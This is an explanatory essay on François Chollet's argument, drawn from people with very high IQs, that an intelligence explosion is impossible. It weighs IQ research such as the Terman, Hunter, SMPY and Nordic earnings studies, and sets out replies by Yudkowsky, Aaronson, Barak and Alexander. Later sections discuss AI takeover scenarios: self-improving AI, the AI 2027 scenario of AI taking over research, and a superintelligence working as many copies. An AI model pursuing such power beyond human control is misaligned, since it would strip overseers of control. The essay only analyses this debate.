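# Chollet's argument from high-IQ people against an intelligence explosion

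## What did Chollet argue from people with very high IQs?

François Chollet is a French AI researcher who created Keras, a popular open-source library for building neural networks, and later the ARC tests, which use puzzles to measure how well an AI system reasons about unfamiliar problems. In 2017, while working at Google, he published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He based part of his argument on the observation that most people with extraordinary IQs do not achieve extraordinary things.

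An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence, in which AI systems design better AI systems. The British mathematician Irving John Good proposed the idea in 1965, in a paper on what he called the first "ultraintelligent machine". He defined it as any machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than people can, including better versions of itself. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

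Chollet argues against a later version of this story, in which a "seed AI" slightly better than people at general problem-solving starts to design its own successors and soon leaves human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who coined the term "seed AI", quotes Chollet's essay almost passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. The quoted passages show that Chollet expects civilization as a whole to build superhuman AI, slowly. He also accepts that a system can improve itself, and called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" in a long interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*. But he denies that improving an artificial brain, and nothing else, would make its abilities take off.

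Chollet objects that Good's line of thought treats intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation, "like the height of a building", as he told Fridman. He thinks intelligence comes from a brain working together with its environment, by which he means everything outside the brain that intelligence depends on, including the body, upbringing, culture, tools, knowledge and opportunities. He uses people with very high IQs as a test case because they have unusual brains but live in much the same world as everyone else.

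### The IQ scale

An IQ score ranks a person against others of the same age. Test designers set the average at 100 and, on most modern tests, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Scores roughly follow a bell-shaped normal curve, and at the high end, each further increase in score is much rarer. The rarity figures below come from a table in Thompson (2019), *Visualising brightness*; the last column applies them to a world population of 8 billion.

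| IQ at or above | Standard deviations above average | Rarity | People worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | about 180 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | about 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,560 | about 250,000 |
| 170 | 4.67 | 1 in 652,598 | about 12,000 |

The bottom rows rest more on theory than on measurement, because any rarity figure for an IQ above 160 is extrapolated from the curve. According to the psychologist Russell Warne (*What does an IQ of 165 mean*), the current Wechsler test for adults stops at 160, and so does the standard scale of the Stanford-Binet, the other classic test. They stop there because too few people score higher to calibrate against. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the publisher of the Wechsler test for children tested 2,200 children to set its norms, only 16 reached 150 on any of the test's combined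 scores. At the request of an association for gifted children, the publisher later produced special norms that run up to 210 and tried them on 108 children whom psychologists had put forward as highly gifted. The highest overall IQ in that group was 162.

Older IQ scores are even harder to interpret, and a reported 170 means little unless you know which test it came from. Early Stanford-Binet tests calculated IQ by dividing a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age, and Warne notes that this made scores in the 160s and 180s far easier to get.

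Even a perfect test would only rank people, because IQ has no unit of problem-solving power. Someone with an IQ of 170 is some 15,000 times rarer than someone with an IQ of 130, but the 40-point difference doesn't measure how much more they can do.

### The argument in steps

Chollet starts from a supposition about "the gears of your brain", in a passage that MIRI quotes. Spelled out, with the unstated links filled in, his reasoning runs like this:

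1. Suppose the brain were the defining factor in how well someone solves problems. Then the rare people with IQs far above the normal range would live far outside the scope of normal lives, "solve problems previously thought unsolvable", and take over the world, which is what some people fear a smarter-than-human AI will do.
2. People with such IQs do none of this.
3. So the brain is not the defining factor. What limits very intelligent people is their environment.
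4. So an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, "would likely not develop greater capabilities than a smart contemporary human".
5. So making an artificial brain better and better would not, on its own, set off an intelligence explosion.

The first half of step 3 follows from the first two steps, because if A would bring about B, and B is absent, then A is false. But this shows only that a remarkable brain is not enough by itself for remarkable power, which hardly anyone disputes. The second half of step 3, that the environment is the limiting factor, is a much stronger claim and needs its own support.

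Step 2 also comes in two strengths, and Chollet uses both. The modest one is that exceptional intelligence does not bring "proportionally exceptional power" over one's circumstances. That would hold even if people with IQs of 170 did noticeably better than people with IQs of 130, so long as they did not do spectacularly better. The bold one is in the longest quotation of the IQ passage, in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely*. There Chollet grants that IQ matters a good deal over most of its range: someone with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to succeed in "navigating the problem of life" than someone with an IQ of 70. Then, he writes, "this correlation breaks down after a certain point". He knows of no evidence that a person at 170 is any more likely to have a greater impact in their field than a person at 130. (Having no evidence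 of a difference is not the same as having evidence of no difference, and which of the two we have is a factual question about the research.)

The software architect Brendan Dixon, who largely agrees with Chollet, gives his argument a strong interpretation. In *The "superintelligent AI myth"*, published by Mind Matters, Dixon summarizes Chollet as arguing that a lack of intelligence holds people back below an IQ of about 70, while increases above about 130 have little effect.

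Chollet cites two famous scientists: the physicist Richard Feynman, who reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and reported one of 124. If those scores are accurate, both men were in the same range as "legions of mediocre scientists". Chollet also asks how many of the roughly 50,000 people alive with IQs of 170 or more will solve a problem even a tenth as significant as Watson's.

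That figure of 50,000 is about four times too high on the modern scale. It seems to come from an older scale with a standard deviation of 16, on which about 1 person in 165,000 would score 170 or above, or about 46,000 of the people alive in 2017. The error doesn't change the form of the argument, but it matters to anyone estimating how many great discoveries such a small group should have made.

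In the same passage, Chollet cites a study by the psychologist Lewis Terman, who followed high-scoring California schoolchildren from the 1920s on, and a 2006 review by Strenze of many studies of IQ and success. In the words that Mind Matters quotes, he says that Strenze found a "visible, if somewhat weak" correlation between IQ and socioeconomic success, and he presents this as confirming what Terman's study had shown first. He then says that the correlation breaks down at the top, but he cites no source for that claim. He may have cited Terman only for the link between IQ and success in the ordinary range.

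### Brains in the wrong place

Chollet supports his claim that environment is what limits intelligence with examples of people whose surroundings gave them little to learn from. MIRI quotes his line that a smart human who grows up in the jungle "is but a hairless ape", along with his point that children who grow up outside human culture never properly acquire language afterwards. He also imagines someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago. This person would probably have spoken a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read or write, and met few intellectual challenges, so they could not have done physics, however good their brain was.

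These cases persuasively show that a good brain needs a rich environment and that a poor enough environment will hold back any brain. This lends Chollet's argument some plausibility, but it doesn't show that the environment holds back the best brains today, when people have libraries, universities and the internet. Chollet sees this gap, but says only that the situation is "a bit better" for most people today and that there is no sign that their opportunities have outrun their cognitive potential. If they had, we would expect very intelligent people to pull far ahead of the merely bright, so the evidence about the present has to come from people with very high IQs.

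He gave a somewhat different account of those people to Fridman. In the part of the interview that circulates as AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says that many people today are probably as intelligent as geniuses, but nobody can tell, because they have never met the right problem. Einstein became Einstein through "a meeting of a genius with a big problem at the right time". Without that meeting he would have remained a patent clerk, and his intelligence would have remained merely potential. (The example is a little awkward, since Einstein published special relativity in 1905 while he was still a patent clerk.)

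This version is hard to reconcile with the claim about 130 and 170. If a great discovery takes both a genius and a great problem, then genius still matters, and a person with an IQ of 130 who met Einstein's problem might have got nowhere with it. Most very intelligent people would achieve less than they could because they lack good problems, not because intelligence stops being useful above some level. Chollet does not choose between the two accounts in the interview, and they have different implications for a machine, since engineers could simply give it the big problems.

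Chollet's essay also contains arguments that do not depend on gifted people. The two main ones are an appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems, and the claim that scientific progress has been linear despite ever more resources.

### Three claims

Three separate claims do the work in the argument from high-IQ people, and each could be true while another is false.

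The plateau claim is that above an IQ of around 130, a higher IQ brings no more achievement. The claim is about people, and researchers can check it by following high scorers through their careers.

Chollet argues that the current bottleneck on what intelligent agents can do is "our environment, not our brain". The quotation is from his essay's closing summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

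The transfer claim is that what limits very intelligent people would also limit a machine more intelligent than any person. Chollet mostly assumes this. He relies on it again when he points out that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than itself, then says that superhuman AIs will be no more able to do so than we are.

Chollet writes that you cannot raise a factory line's output just by speeding up the conveyor belt, a comparison that helps show how his claims fit together. Suppose an inspector visits many factories and finds that those with faster belts produce no more goods than the rest (the plateau). She concludes that the workstations along the belt are too slow to keep up (the bottleneck). She then advises against a new factory with a belt a thousand times faster, because it would have the same slow workstations (the transfer).

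Her advice fails if any one of the three is wrong. If factories with faster belts do produce more, then belt speed still matters and the workstations aren't the only limit on output. If output is flat but her speedometer stops working at high speeds, or the belts she compared hardly differ in speed, she has learned little about the workstations. If the new factory has a different kind of workstation, her conclusion may be wrong there even if it holds for every factory she visited.

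If people with IQs of 170 achieve more than people with IQs of 130 in the same world, Chollet's bottleneck claim is false as he states it, and a machine well beyond 170 might achieve still more. Even a real plateau in achievement would not settle the matter, because it could result from tests that cannot tell 150 from 170, or from a gap between what IQ tests measure and what enables people to make discoveries.

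Boaz (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, accepts much of what Chollet says about gifted individuals but rejects his conclusion about machines. He agrees that the people who changed history typically had other advantages besides intelligence, and he mentions William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who ended up in obscurity. But he thinks that simulating a population of average people, in greater numbers and at greater speed, would accelerate scientific discovery, even if none of them had an IQ above 100.

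## Do people with the highest IQs achieve no more than the merely bright?

To test the plateau claim properly, researchers would have to compare people with IQs far above 130 with people near 130, using a test that can distinguish between them and an outcome that few people reach. Most of the evidence people cite for a plateau instead comes from groups of very bright children who grow up, do well, and win no Nobel prizes.

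### Terman's children

The best-known group of this kind is Lewis Terman's. Terman had adapted a French school test into the Stanford-Binet, and in 1921 he began looking for gifted Californian children. According to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000), his assistants searched elementary schools in Los Angeles, San Francisco and the East Bay and found a core group of 643 children with IQs of 135 or higher. Terman added subjects from earlier studies, young people whom principals or volunteer testers recommended, many siblings, and his own son and daughter. By 1928 he had 1,528 subjects.

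The children in Terman's study did well as adults. Two-thirds earned bachelor's degrees, ten times the national rate. They also earned 97 PhDs and 57 medical degrees, and 92 became lawyers. In 1954 the men in white-collar jobs had a median salary of $10,556, against about $5,800 for white-collar men nationally. Their success wasn't due to IQ alone, since most came from white, urban, middle-class families, and Terman wrote recommendation letters for them and helped several get into universities. None of them won a Nobel or a Pulitzer, according to Albert Hastorf, a later director of the study. Two boys whom Terman's team tested and turned down, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, each later won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

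Nobel prizes are so rare that we can learn very little about who wins them from a group of 1,528 children. Suppose one person in a million wins a Nobel, and children like Terman's are 100 times likelier to win one than the average person. Even then, the expected number of laureates among 1,528 such children is only 0.15, and there is an 86% chance of seeing none.

The result depends on the base rate of laureates in the whole population. Terman's team drew on about 168,000 candidates, at least two of whom won Nobels, which is closer to 12 per million. The table shows the result for each rate.

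| Laureates per million people | Advantage of the high-IQ group | Expected laureates among 1,528 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100-fold | 0.15 | 86% |
| 12 | none | 0.02 | 98% |
| 12 | 10-fold | 0.18 | 83% |
| 12 | 100-fold | 1.8 | 16% |

So at the higher rate, the absence of laureates is some evidence against a 100-fold advantage. It hardly helps distinguish a 10-fold advantage from none, and a 10-fold advantage would matter a great deal. The higher rate is also suspect because it is based on the same two men whose rejection made the story famous.

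Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman*, simulated Terman's sampling procedure to estimate the chance that he would have picked one or both future Nobel laureates out of 168,000 candidates. Their model accounted for how unreliable the IQ scores were and how closely IQ is related to winning a Nobel. They found that he was unlikely to pick either, mostly because laureates are so rare and his cut-off was so high, and that any change of method that would have caught them was impractical. They think predicting eminence at this level takes a variety of measures, some of them non-cognitive.

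A better argument for a plateau compares the group's members with one another. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* contrasts those who "made it" with those who didn't, and holds that intelligence was not the deciding factor. But nearly everyone in the comparison had already passed a high cut-off on a childhood test, so the remaining differences in score were small and partly noise. Height would also look unimportant in basketball if we compared only professional players, using a single measurement from primary school.

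### The Hunter children

Noise in childhood scores matters even more for Hunter College Elementary School in New York, which admits children based on IQ tests taken at around kindergarten age. For the 1993 book *Genius Revisited*, Rena Subotnik and three co-authors followed up pupils who had attended the school between 1948 and 1960. Of about 600 former pupils, 210 returned questionnaires. Their mean IQ at admission was 157.

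*Genius Revisited Revisited*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, summarizes the book's findings and criticizes its conclusions. Over 80% of the respondents had at least a master's degree, and 68% of the men and 40% of the women had a doctorate or a degree in law or medicine. Among the men, 20% were lawyers, 18% doctors and 16% professors. Yet the book's foreword expresses regret that there were "no creative rebels to shake society out of its complacency". The book raises two possible explanations: that the school had failed its pupils, or that IQ was just a threshold people must pass to have a chance of exceptional achievement.

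Gwern's first objection is that the study does not account for the base rate. If one person in a million becomes a science laureate, you would expect even one among 600 pupils only if they were more than 1,600 times likelier than average to win. Even then, there would be a 37% chance of none.

Gwern's second objection is regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for an extreme score to score closer to average when measured again. A five-year-old who scores 157 is bright, but probably also had a good day or developed early. Gwern uses the correlation between early-childhood and adult IQs to estimate that the group averaged about 133 as adults. Their childhood scores were 57 points above average, and a correlation of just under 0.6 shrinks that to 33. If he is right, most of the adults in the study had IQs in the 130s, so it can't show what happens far above that.

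As a check, Gwern looks at Hunter's associated high school, which selects pupils in adolescence, when scores predict adult IQ better. He finds nearly 100 high school alumni with Wikipedia entries, and only a handful from the elementary school. That fits his explanation, but the comparison is rough, because having a Wikipedia entry is an odd measure of achievement and a school that selects adolescents also selects for motivation and schooling.

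### What did Feynman's test measure?

Chollet also starts from great scientists and looks back at their IQ scores. Feynman's 126 came from a school test, and such tests often had low ceilings. If the highest possible score on his was about 135, a perfect result in mathematics and a 115 on the verbal part would average 125. We don't know whether this happened, but the test missed most of the mathematical ability Feynman showed in 1939, when he was among the five top scorers in the Putnam, the hardest mathematics competition for American undergraduates.

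Sources disagree about the scores even where the testing is well documented. The psychologist Anders Ericsson gave Shockley's childhood IQ as 125. Gwern puts it 11 points below Terman's nominal cut-off, which would make it about 129. In a passage that the physicist Stephen Hsu quotes on his blog Information Processing (2012), the intelligence researcher Arthur Jensen says that two physics laureates whom Terman tested had well-authenticated scores in the mid-130s.

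Jensen also thinks there is a threshold, somewhere between 1.5 and 2 standard deviations above average (an IQ of about 122 to 130), but he means a minimum below which few if any people become known for significant intellectual work. This is easy to confuse with a plateau, but even if great science requires an IQ of at least 125, every further point could still help.

Around 1950, the psychologist Anne Roe gave 64 eminent scientists verbal, spatial and mathematical problems meant to be hard enough to measure their ability. To convert the results to IQs, she gave the same problems to doctoral students who also took standard tests. The scientists' median scores were 166 verbal, 137 spatial and 154 mathematical, though the physicists skipped the mathematical test because it was too easy for them. People with science doctorates average perhaps 130. If IQ stopped mattering above that level, eminent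 scientists should score about the same as their colleagues, but Roe's scientists scored well above that average.

Her exact numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily, because the highest ones are extrapolations and decades of reading and writing may have raised the verbal results. Some individuals also scored in the 120s on at least one test, so the scores that Feynman and Watson reported aren't outlandish.

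Most great discoverers could have IQs below 170 even if IQ mattered enormously. For each person above 170, there are about 15,000 above 130. Suppose, only as an illustration, that everyone between 130 and 170 has the same small chance of making a great discovery, and that people above 170 have 1,000 times that chance. There would still be about 15 great discoverers between 130 and 170 for each one above 170, so only about 1 in 16 would come from the top group. Someone reading their biographies would mostly read about people below 170, and could easily conclude that IQ stops mattering past a certain point. Testing that conclusion requires comparing achievements per person at each IQ level.

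### Comparisons within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) comes closest to doing this. Since the early 1970s its researchers have given 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for people several years older. Almost no child gets everything right, so the exam can separate the top 1% from the top 0.01%.

Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), in *Top 1 in 10,000*, tracked 320 of the highest scorers for ten years. These young people pursued doctorates at more than 50 times the base rate of about 1%. In SMPY's first cohort, which came from the top 1% in mathematical reasoning, 33% of the men and 25% of the women earned doctorates. On these figures, the rate rises from roughly 30% in the top 1% to roughly 50% in the top 0.01%.

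A second group makes this less clear. Duke University's talent search found 259 adolescents of the same rare ability, and Makel and colleagues (2016) reported on them at age 40 in *When lightning strikes twice*. Only 37% had doctorates, barely more than among the men in SMPY's first cohort. But 9% held patents and 7.5% had academic tenure, more than half of those at research-intensive universities.

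A doctorate is a crude measure of achievement, since tens of thousands of people earn one every year and it doesn't distinguish the exceptional ones from the rest. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), who have long led SMPY, argue that measures like this make achievement falsely appear to level off at high ability. They say a fair test needs an ability test that can distinguish among top scorers, a large sample, several outcomes that are rare or have high ceilings, and enough years for people to develop expertise. When a study meets all four conditions, they write, "the illusion of a threshold effect dissipates". They are judging their own research programme, but the conditions are sensible, and neither the Terman study nor the Hunter study meets them.

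The top 1% as a whole do have a large advantage in achieving rarer outcomes. About 10% of one SMPY cohort of 677 had reached "eminence" 35 years later, for example as full professors at major research universities or as senior executives, according to Information Processing (2019). Hsu guesses that about 1 person in 1,000 in the general population gets that far, which would make the cohort 100 times likelier to do so. But this compares the cohort with average people, and Chollet already accepts that people with an IQ of 130 have an advantage over people with an IQ of 100.

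*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) describes Finnish research that used data on a whole population to match patent filings to the cognitive tests that conscripts take. The share of inventors rose with scores on the visuospatial test, which resembles a standard IQ test, from under 1% among men below the median to about 7% among those with the highest score. The share did not level off within the range the test could measure.

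### Top earners in Sweden, Finland and Norway

The best evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden, where Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the conscription tests of 59,000 men to their later wages. Average ability rose with wages over most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year it levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean (an IQ of about 115). The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages. The researchers found a similar but weaker plateau for job prestige. They think "family resources or luck" explain extreme success better than ability does (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

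This is a large study of a nearly complete population, and it counts against the belief that the market reliably pays the cleverest people most. It is less useful for comparing people with IQs of 130 and 170, for two reasons.

The first is the Swedish military's test, which reports ability on a nine-point scale. On the standard definition of such a scale, the top score covers everyone with an IQ of about 126 or higher, so a man at 130 and a man at 170 would both score 9.

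The second is that Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able the top earners are, whereas the plateau claim is about how much more the most able achieve. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* uses a model by Denrell and Liu, in which early luck brings further success, to explain how the answers can differ. The arithmetic is the same as with the great scientists. Moderately able people vastly outnumber the extremely able, so lucky people of moderate ability fill most of the top places, even though the extremely able still do better on average.

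The Swedish result also did not hold in Finland, where Terviö repeated the analysis on 336,000 men, measuring earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. The curves relating test scores to earnings look almost identical in the two countries below the top tenth of earners, but above it the Finnish curve gets steeper. In Finland, 29% of the top 1% of earners had the highest possible test score, while in Sweden the share with the highest score fell steeply towards the very top of earnings. Because the plateau claim is about how earnings change with ability, Terviö also compared average earnings across ability levels. Earnings rose at every level, and more steeply among the highest scorers.

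He later joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg to study more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the results are very similar in the two countries, and in both the relationship between IQ and earnings is steepest at the top, whether you plot earnings against IQ or IQ against earnings. Almost none of the top earners had low scores, although some high scorers earned very little.

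Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that the countries may draw the line between wages and capital income differently, which would matter most for the rich, or that some future high earners in Sweden didn't try very hard on the test. He can't think of an economic mechanism that would make such similar countries differ. Two countries against one isn't decisive, but a plateau that appears in only one of three similar countries is a poor basis for a general law about intelligence. The Finnish data do support Chollet in another way, because scores on a personality test, covering traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation, rise with earnings in much the same way as cognitive scores do.

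### Power, and the people above 160

Chollet's claim about IQs of 130 and 170 concerns impact in a person's field. Income is a poor measure of that, since a brilliant mathematician may earn less than a mediocre banker. The patent and SMPY results are better measures, and they are evidence against a plateau, at least as far up as the tests can measure.

Chollet's claim about power is better supported. In *Who rises to the top*, Kell, Benbow and colleagues (2013) followed the 320 highest SMPY scorers to age 38 and found many of them in leadership positions in business, law, medicine and science. Their careers were impressive, but none of them took control of anything much larger than an organization. In Sweden, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability, according to Linköping University (2023). All of this evidence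 is consistent with the modest version of Chollet's argument, that exceptional intelligence doesn't bring "proportionally exceptional power".

Chollet's stronger claim, that an IQ of 170 is no better than 130, has little support, but nobody has tested it directly at 170. The SMPY and Duke groups together contain 579 people from the top 1 in 10,000. That cutoff is an IQ of about 156 on the modern scale, although Makel and colleagues describe their group as 160 or above, which fits the older scale. Only about 1 in 65 people above that cutoff would score above 170, so even with perfect selection, the two groups would contain about nine of them.

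## Would the limits on gifted people also limit machines?

Even if very intelligent people do hit a ceiling, Chollet's argument applies to AI only if the same limits would apply to machines. Someone with an IQ of 170 has one body, about 16 waking hours a day and a brain of roughly ordinary size, and a machine need not share any of these limits. In his December 2017 reply, Yudkowsky says little about Chollet's facts about gifted people and focuses on whether they are evidence about machines.

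### One make of brain

In his reply, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky points out that Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. He also thinks it can't have contained much machinery that other brains lack, because of how sexual reproduction works. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each of them. Each child gets a new mixture of its parents' genes, so only about 1 in 1,000 would have all ten. The complete ability would then appear too rarely for natural selection to favour the genes behind it. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, and people differ in smaller ways, such as the size of a part or whether it assembled properly.

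So he thinks the variation in intelligence among people doesn't limit what other minds could do. If you timed a hundred cars of one model, you would learn how much their speeds vary, but very little about how fast a vehicle can go.

Many genes with tiny effects can add up to large differences in ability without any new machinery, so the genetics doesn't show that people are all about equally able. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) mentions a calculation by Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering, taken to its logical conclusion, could produce people 100 standard deviations above average. That figure is hard to interpret, because IQ only ranks people and there would be nobody to rank them against. But if anything like it is possible, even the ordinary human design could produce people far more intelligent than anyone who has lived, and Yudkowsky's conclusion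 would hold for a different reason.

### Chimpanzees and Go

Yudkowsky then applies Chollet's reasoning to chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. If the limits on a species' smartest members also applied to anything smarter, humans could never have walked on the Moon, but they have.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong that responds to Chollet by name, argues that human control over other animals is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards, but leopards still kill them. In general, the smartest animal in a place doesn't control it. Humans may have crossed some divide that other animals haven't, and nobody knows whether there is another divide above us.

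Several commenters on the post think culture separates humans from chimpanzees, because humans copy one another well enough for knowledge to build up over generations. One commenter quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this case in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, and *Limits to Learning* draws on him to question whether raw intelligence took humans past the other clever animals. If Henrich is right, the chimpanzee comparison partly supports Chollet, who also thinks that most human intelligence is outside the brain.

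But culture can't be the whole explanation, because absorbing it takes a certain kind of brain. A chimpanzee raised in a human home never learns to read. A machine might absorb much more culture than we can, and one commenter notes that language models already train on far more text than anyone could read. Another thinks that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, which would leave speed as the only way for machines to surpass us, though that advantage could still be very large.

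Yudkowsky's other example is the board game Go, which people learn from stronger players and a huge stock of recorded games. He says that no one, not even the mathematician John von Neumann, could have reinvented all that knowledge alone and then beaten the best players. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, did this in 2017 after three days of playing only against itself. So the range of an ability among people doesn't always show how far that ability can go. Anyone who thinks it does for general intelligence has to explain what makes that case special.

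One possible explanation is that Go can be simulated entirely on a computer. AlphaGo Zero could therefore play millions of games in three days, whereas a drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond. The program's design differed from a human brain, but it also had a much richer environment for learning Go, so Chollet could cite it as an example of his own view. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that Go differs from general intelligence. He answers that civilization also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since "we didn't learn from aliens". That is true, but it took thousands of years, and faster chips don't speed up physical processes.

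Yudkowsky disputes Chollet's claim that only a whole civilization, and no single AI, could design a smarter AI. He cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, led by four chess masters. Brains that can communicate only through slow human language don't combine their abilities very well, so a single mind may not need to be thousands of times better than its rivals to beat thousands of them. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) gives the more recent example of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which exceeds each member of the team that built it in many fields. Building it took a team, as Chollet would expect, but the blogger points out that a single model can also run as thousands or millions of agents.

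### What does von Neumann tell us?

In his December 2017 blog post *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarizes Chollet's argument about very intelligent people and adds in brackets, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Von Neumann helped found game theory and design early computers, and people often call him the cleverest person of the twentieth century.

The three people Aaronson names are good counterexamples to the idea that exceptional minds never solve problems that had defeated everyone else. But he chose them for their achievements, so they don't show how often people that intelligent succeed, and none of them took over the world. He finds "some valuable critiques" in Chollet's essay, but nothing close to a proof that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thinks Chollet's certainty is as unwarranted as that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil on the other side, and says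 he doesn't know how much more of human thinking machines could match with a few more orders of magnitude of computing power.

Yudkowsky uses von Neumann differently. He imagines a world in which a machine could get a great deal done if it had a brain 100 times the size of von Neumann's, thought a million times faster and had every human talent to the full. Von Neumann himself would probably be about as impressive in that world as he was in ours, since he had neither the size nor the speed. So we can't learn much from him about whether we live in such a world.

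Suppose you think it equally likely that superhuman machines would be very powerful or would meet the same limits as people. If they would meet the same limits, von Neumann was certain to achieve no more than he did. If they would be very powerful, suppose there was still a 90% chance that he would achieve no more. His record should then lower your confidence in powerful machines only from 50% to about 47%. But if you put that chance at only 20%, because great intelligence should already have made some people enormously powerful, your confidence should fall to about 17%. Yudkowsky's point is sound, but how much it matters depends on how large the differences between people are.

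### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky thinks the differences between people are tiny, and describes humans as "one tiny little dot" among all possible minds. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* presents evidence that the human range is substantial compared with the space below it, but doesn't address how far intelligence could extend above the human range.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, doesn't seem to have replied directly to Chollet's essay. But a few months earlier he had discussed the width of the human range, in the post that mentions Hsu's calculation. He had found Yudkowsky's picture convincing until he saw data from the researcher Katja Grace showing that chess programs took about 50 years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Alexander also looks at brain size, which he considers a very weak proxy for intelligence.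 In one sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. A large chimpanzee's brain is about 500 cubic centimetres, so the difference of 450 within the sample is not much smaller than the gap of about 550 between the chimpanzee and the smallest human brain.

A wide range of human intelligence helps Chollet's argument, because if a big difference in intelligence brings only modest power, that is some evidence that even more intelligence would also bring only modest power. But Alexander also notes on Slate Star Codex that evolution produced this range quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

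Even if returns to intelligence shrink within the human range (the patent data and the Finnish and Norwegian earnings are evidence against this), we couldn't tell from that whether achievement has a ceiling. The table shows two invented curves, both with shrinking returns. On the first, achievement grows without limit, as the square root of ability, while on the second it can never exceed twice the level of an average person.

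| Ability (average person = 1) | Achievement without a ceiling | Achievement with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.00 |

The ratio between the largest and smallest brains in Alexander's sample is roughly 1.4. At 1.4, the two curves give 1.18 and 1.17, a difference too small for any study of people's careers to detect, but for a machine with 10,000 times our ability, they differ by a factor of 50.

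Shrinking returns would still give Chollet a better argument against an explosion, because an explosion requires each generation of AI to improve substantially on the one before. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. By his arithmetic, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only about 70% as intelligent as itself, since the square root of 2 is about 70% of 2.

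But this seems to leave out that the team, on Naam's assumption, built an AI twice as intelligent as itself. If the same rule applies to the AI, it also gets that factor of two, and its successor is about 2.8 times as intelligent as the team, or 41% more intelligent than the AI. The next two gains are 19% and 9%, and intelligence levels off at four times the team's. The gains would therefore shrink, as Chollet's side expects, but the machines would still become much more intelligent than the team.

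### Can many copies escape one person's limits?

Some of the limits on gifted people exist because there is only one of each person. The computer scientist Boaz Barak imagined a large, fast population of simulated minds, which wouldn't have this problem. In 2017 he thought an algorithm would soon score an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is. He also disagrees with Chollet about the pace of science. Barak believes progress is accelerating because discoveries become tools for further discoveries, as when quantum physics helps engineers build computers and computer simulations then help physicists.

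Alexander also thinks numbers matter. In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. His two guests had just published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon transform the economy. Patel suggested that intelligence might matter much less than they assumed, and cited Henrich's examples of European explorers who starved in places where local people found plenty to eat.

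Alexander called this an unfair comparison because Aboriginal Australians had a head start of some 50,000 years. He argued that a team of ethnobotanists (scientists who study how people use plants) with modern technology would work out which plants are safe in far less time. He expects a superintelligence to start behind in the same way and then catch up quickly, because it would need fewer examples to learn from and could divide the work among hundreds of thousands of copies. Both would also have a head start of their own, the ethnobotanists from modern science and the machine from being trained on what people have already written.

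His best example is about management at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. He thinks the company moved so fast partly because Musk pressed his workers about individual parts, and that its main limit was the number of hours in Musk's day. A rocket might have 10,000 parts in its supply chain, and a superintelligence could assign a copy of itself to each one. Musk's surroundings do limit him, as Chollet would say, but a machine wouldn't have the same problem.

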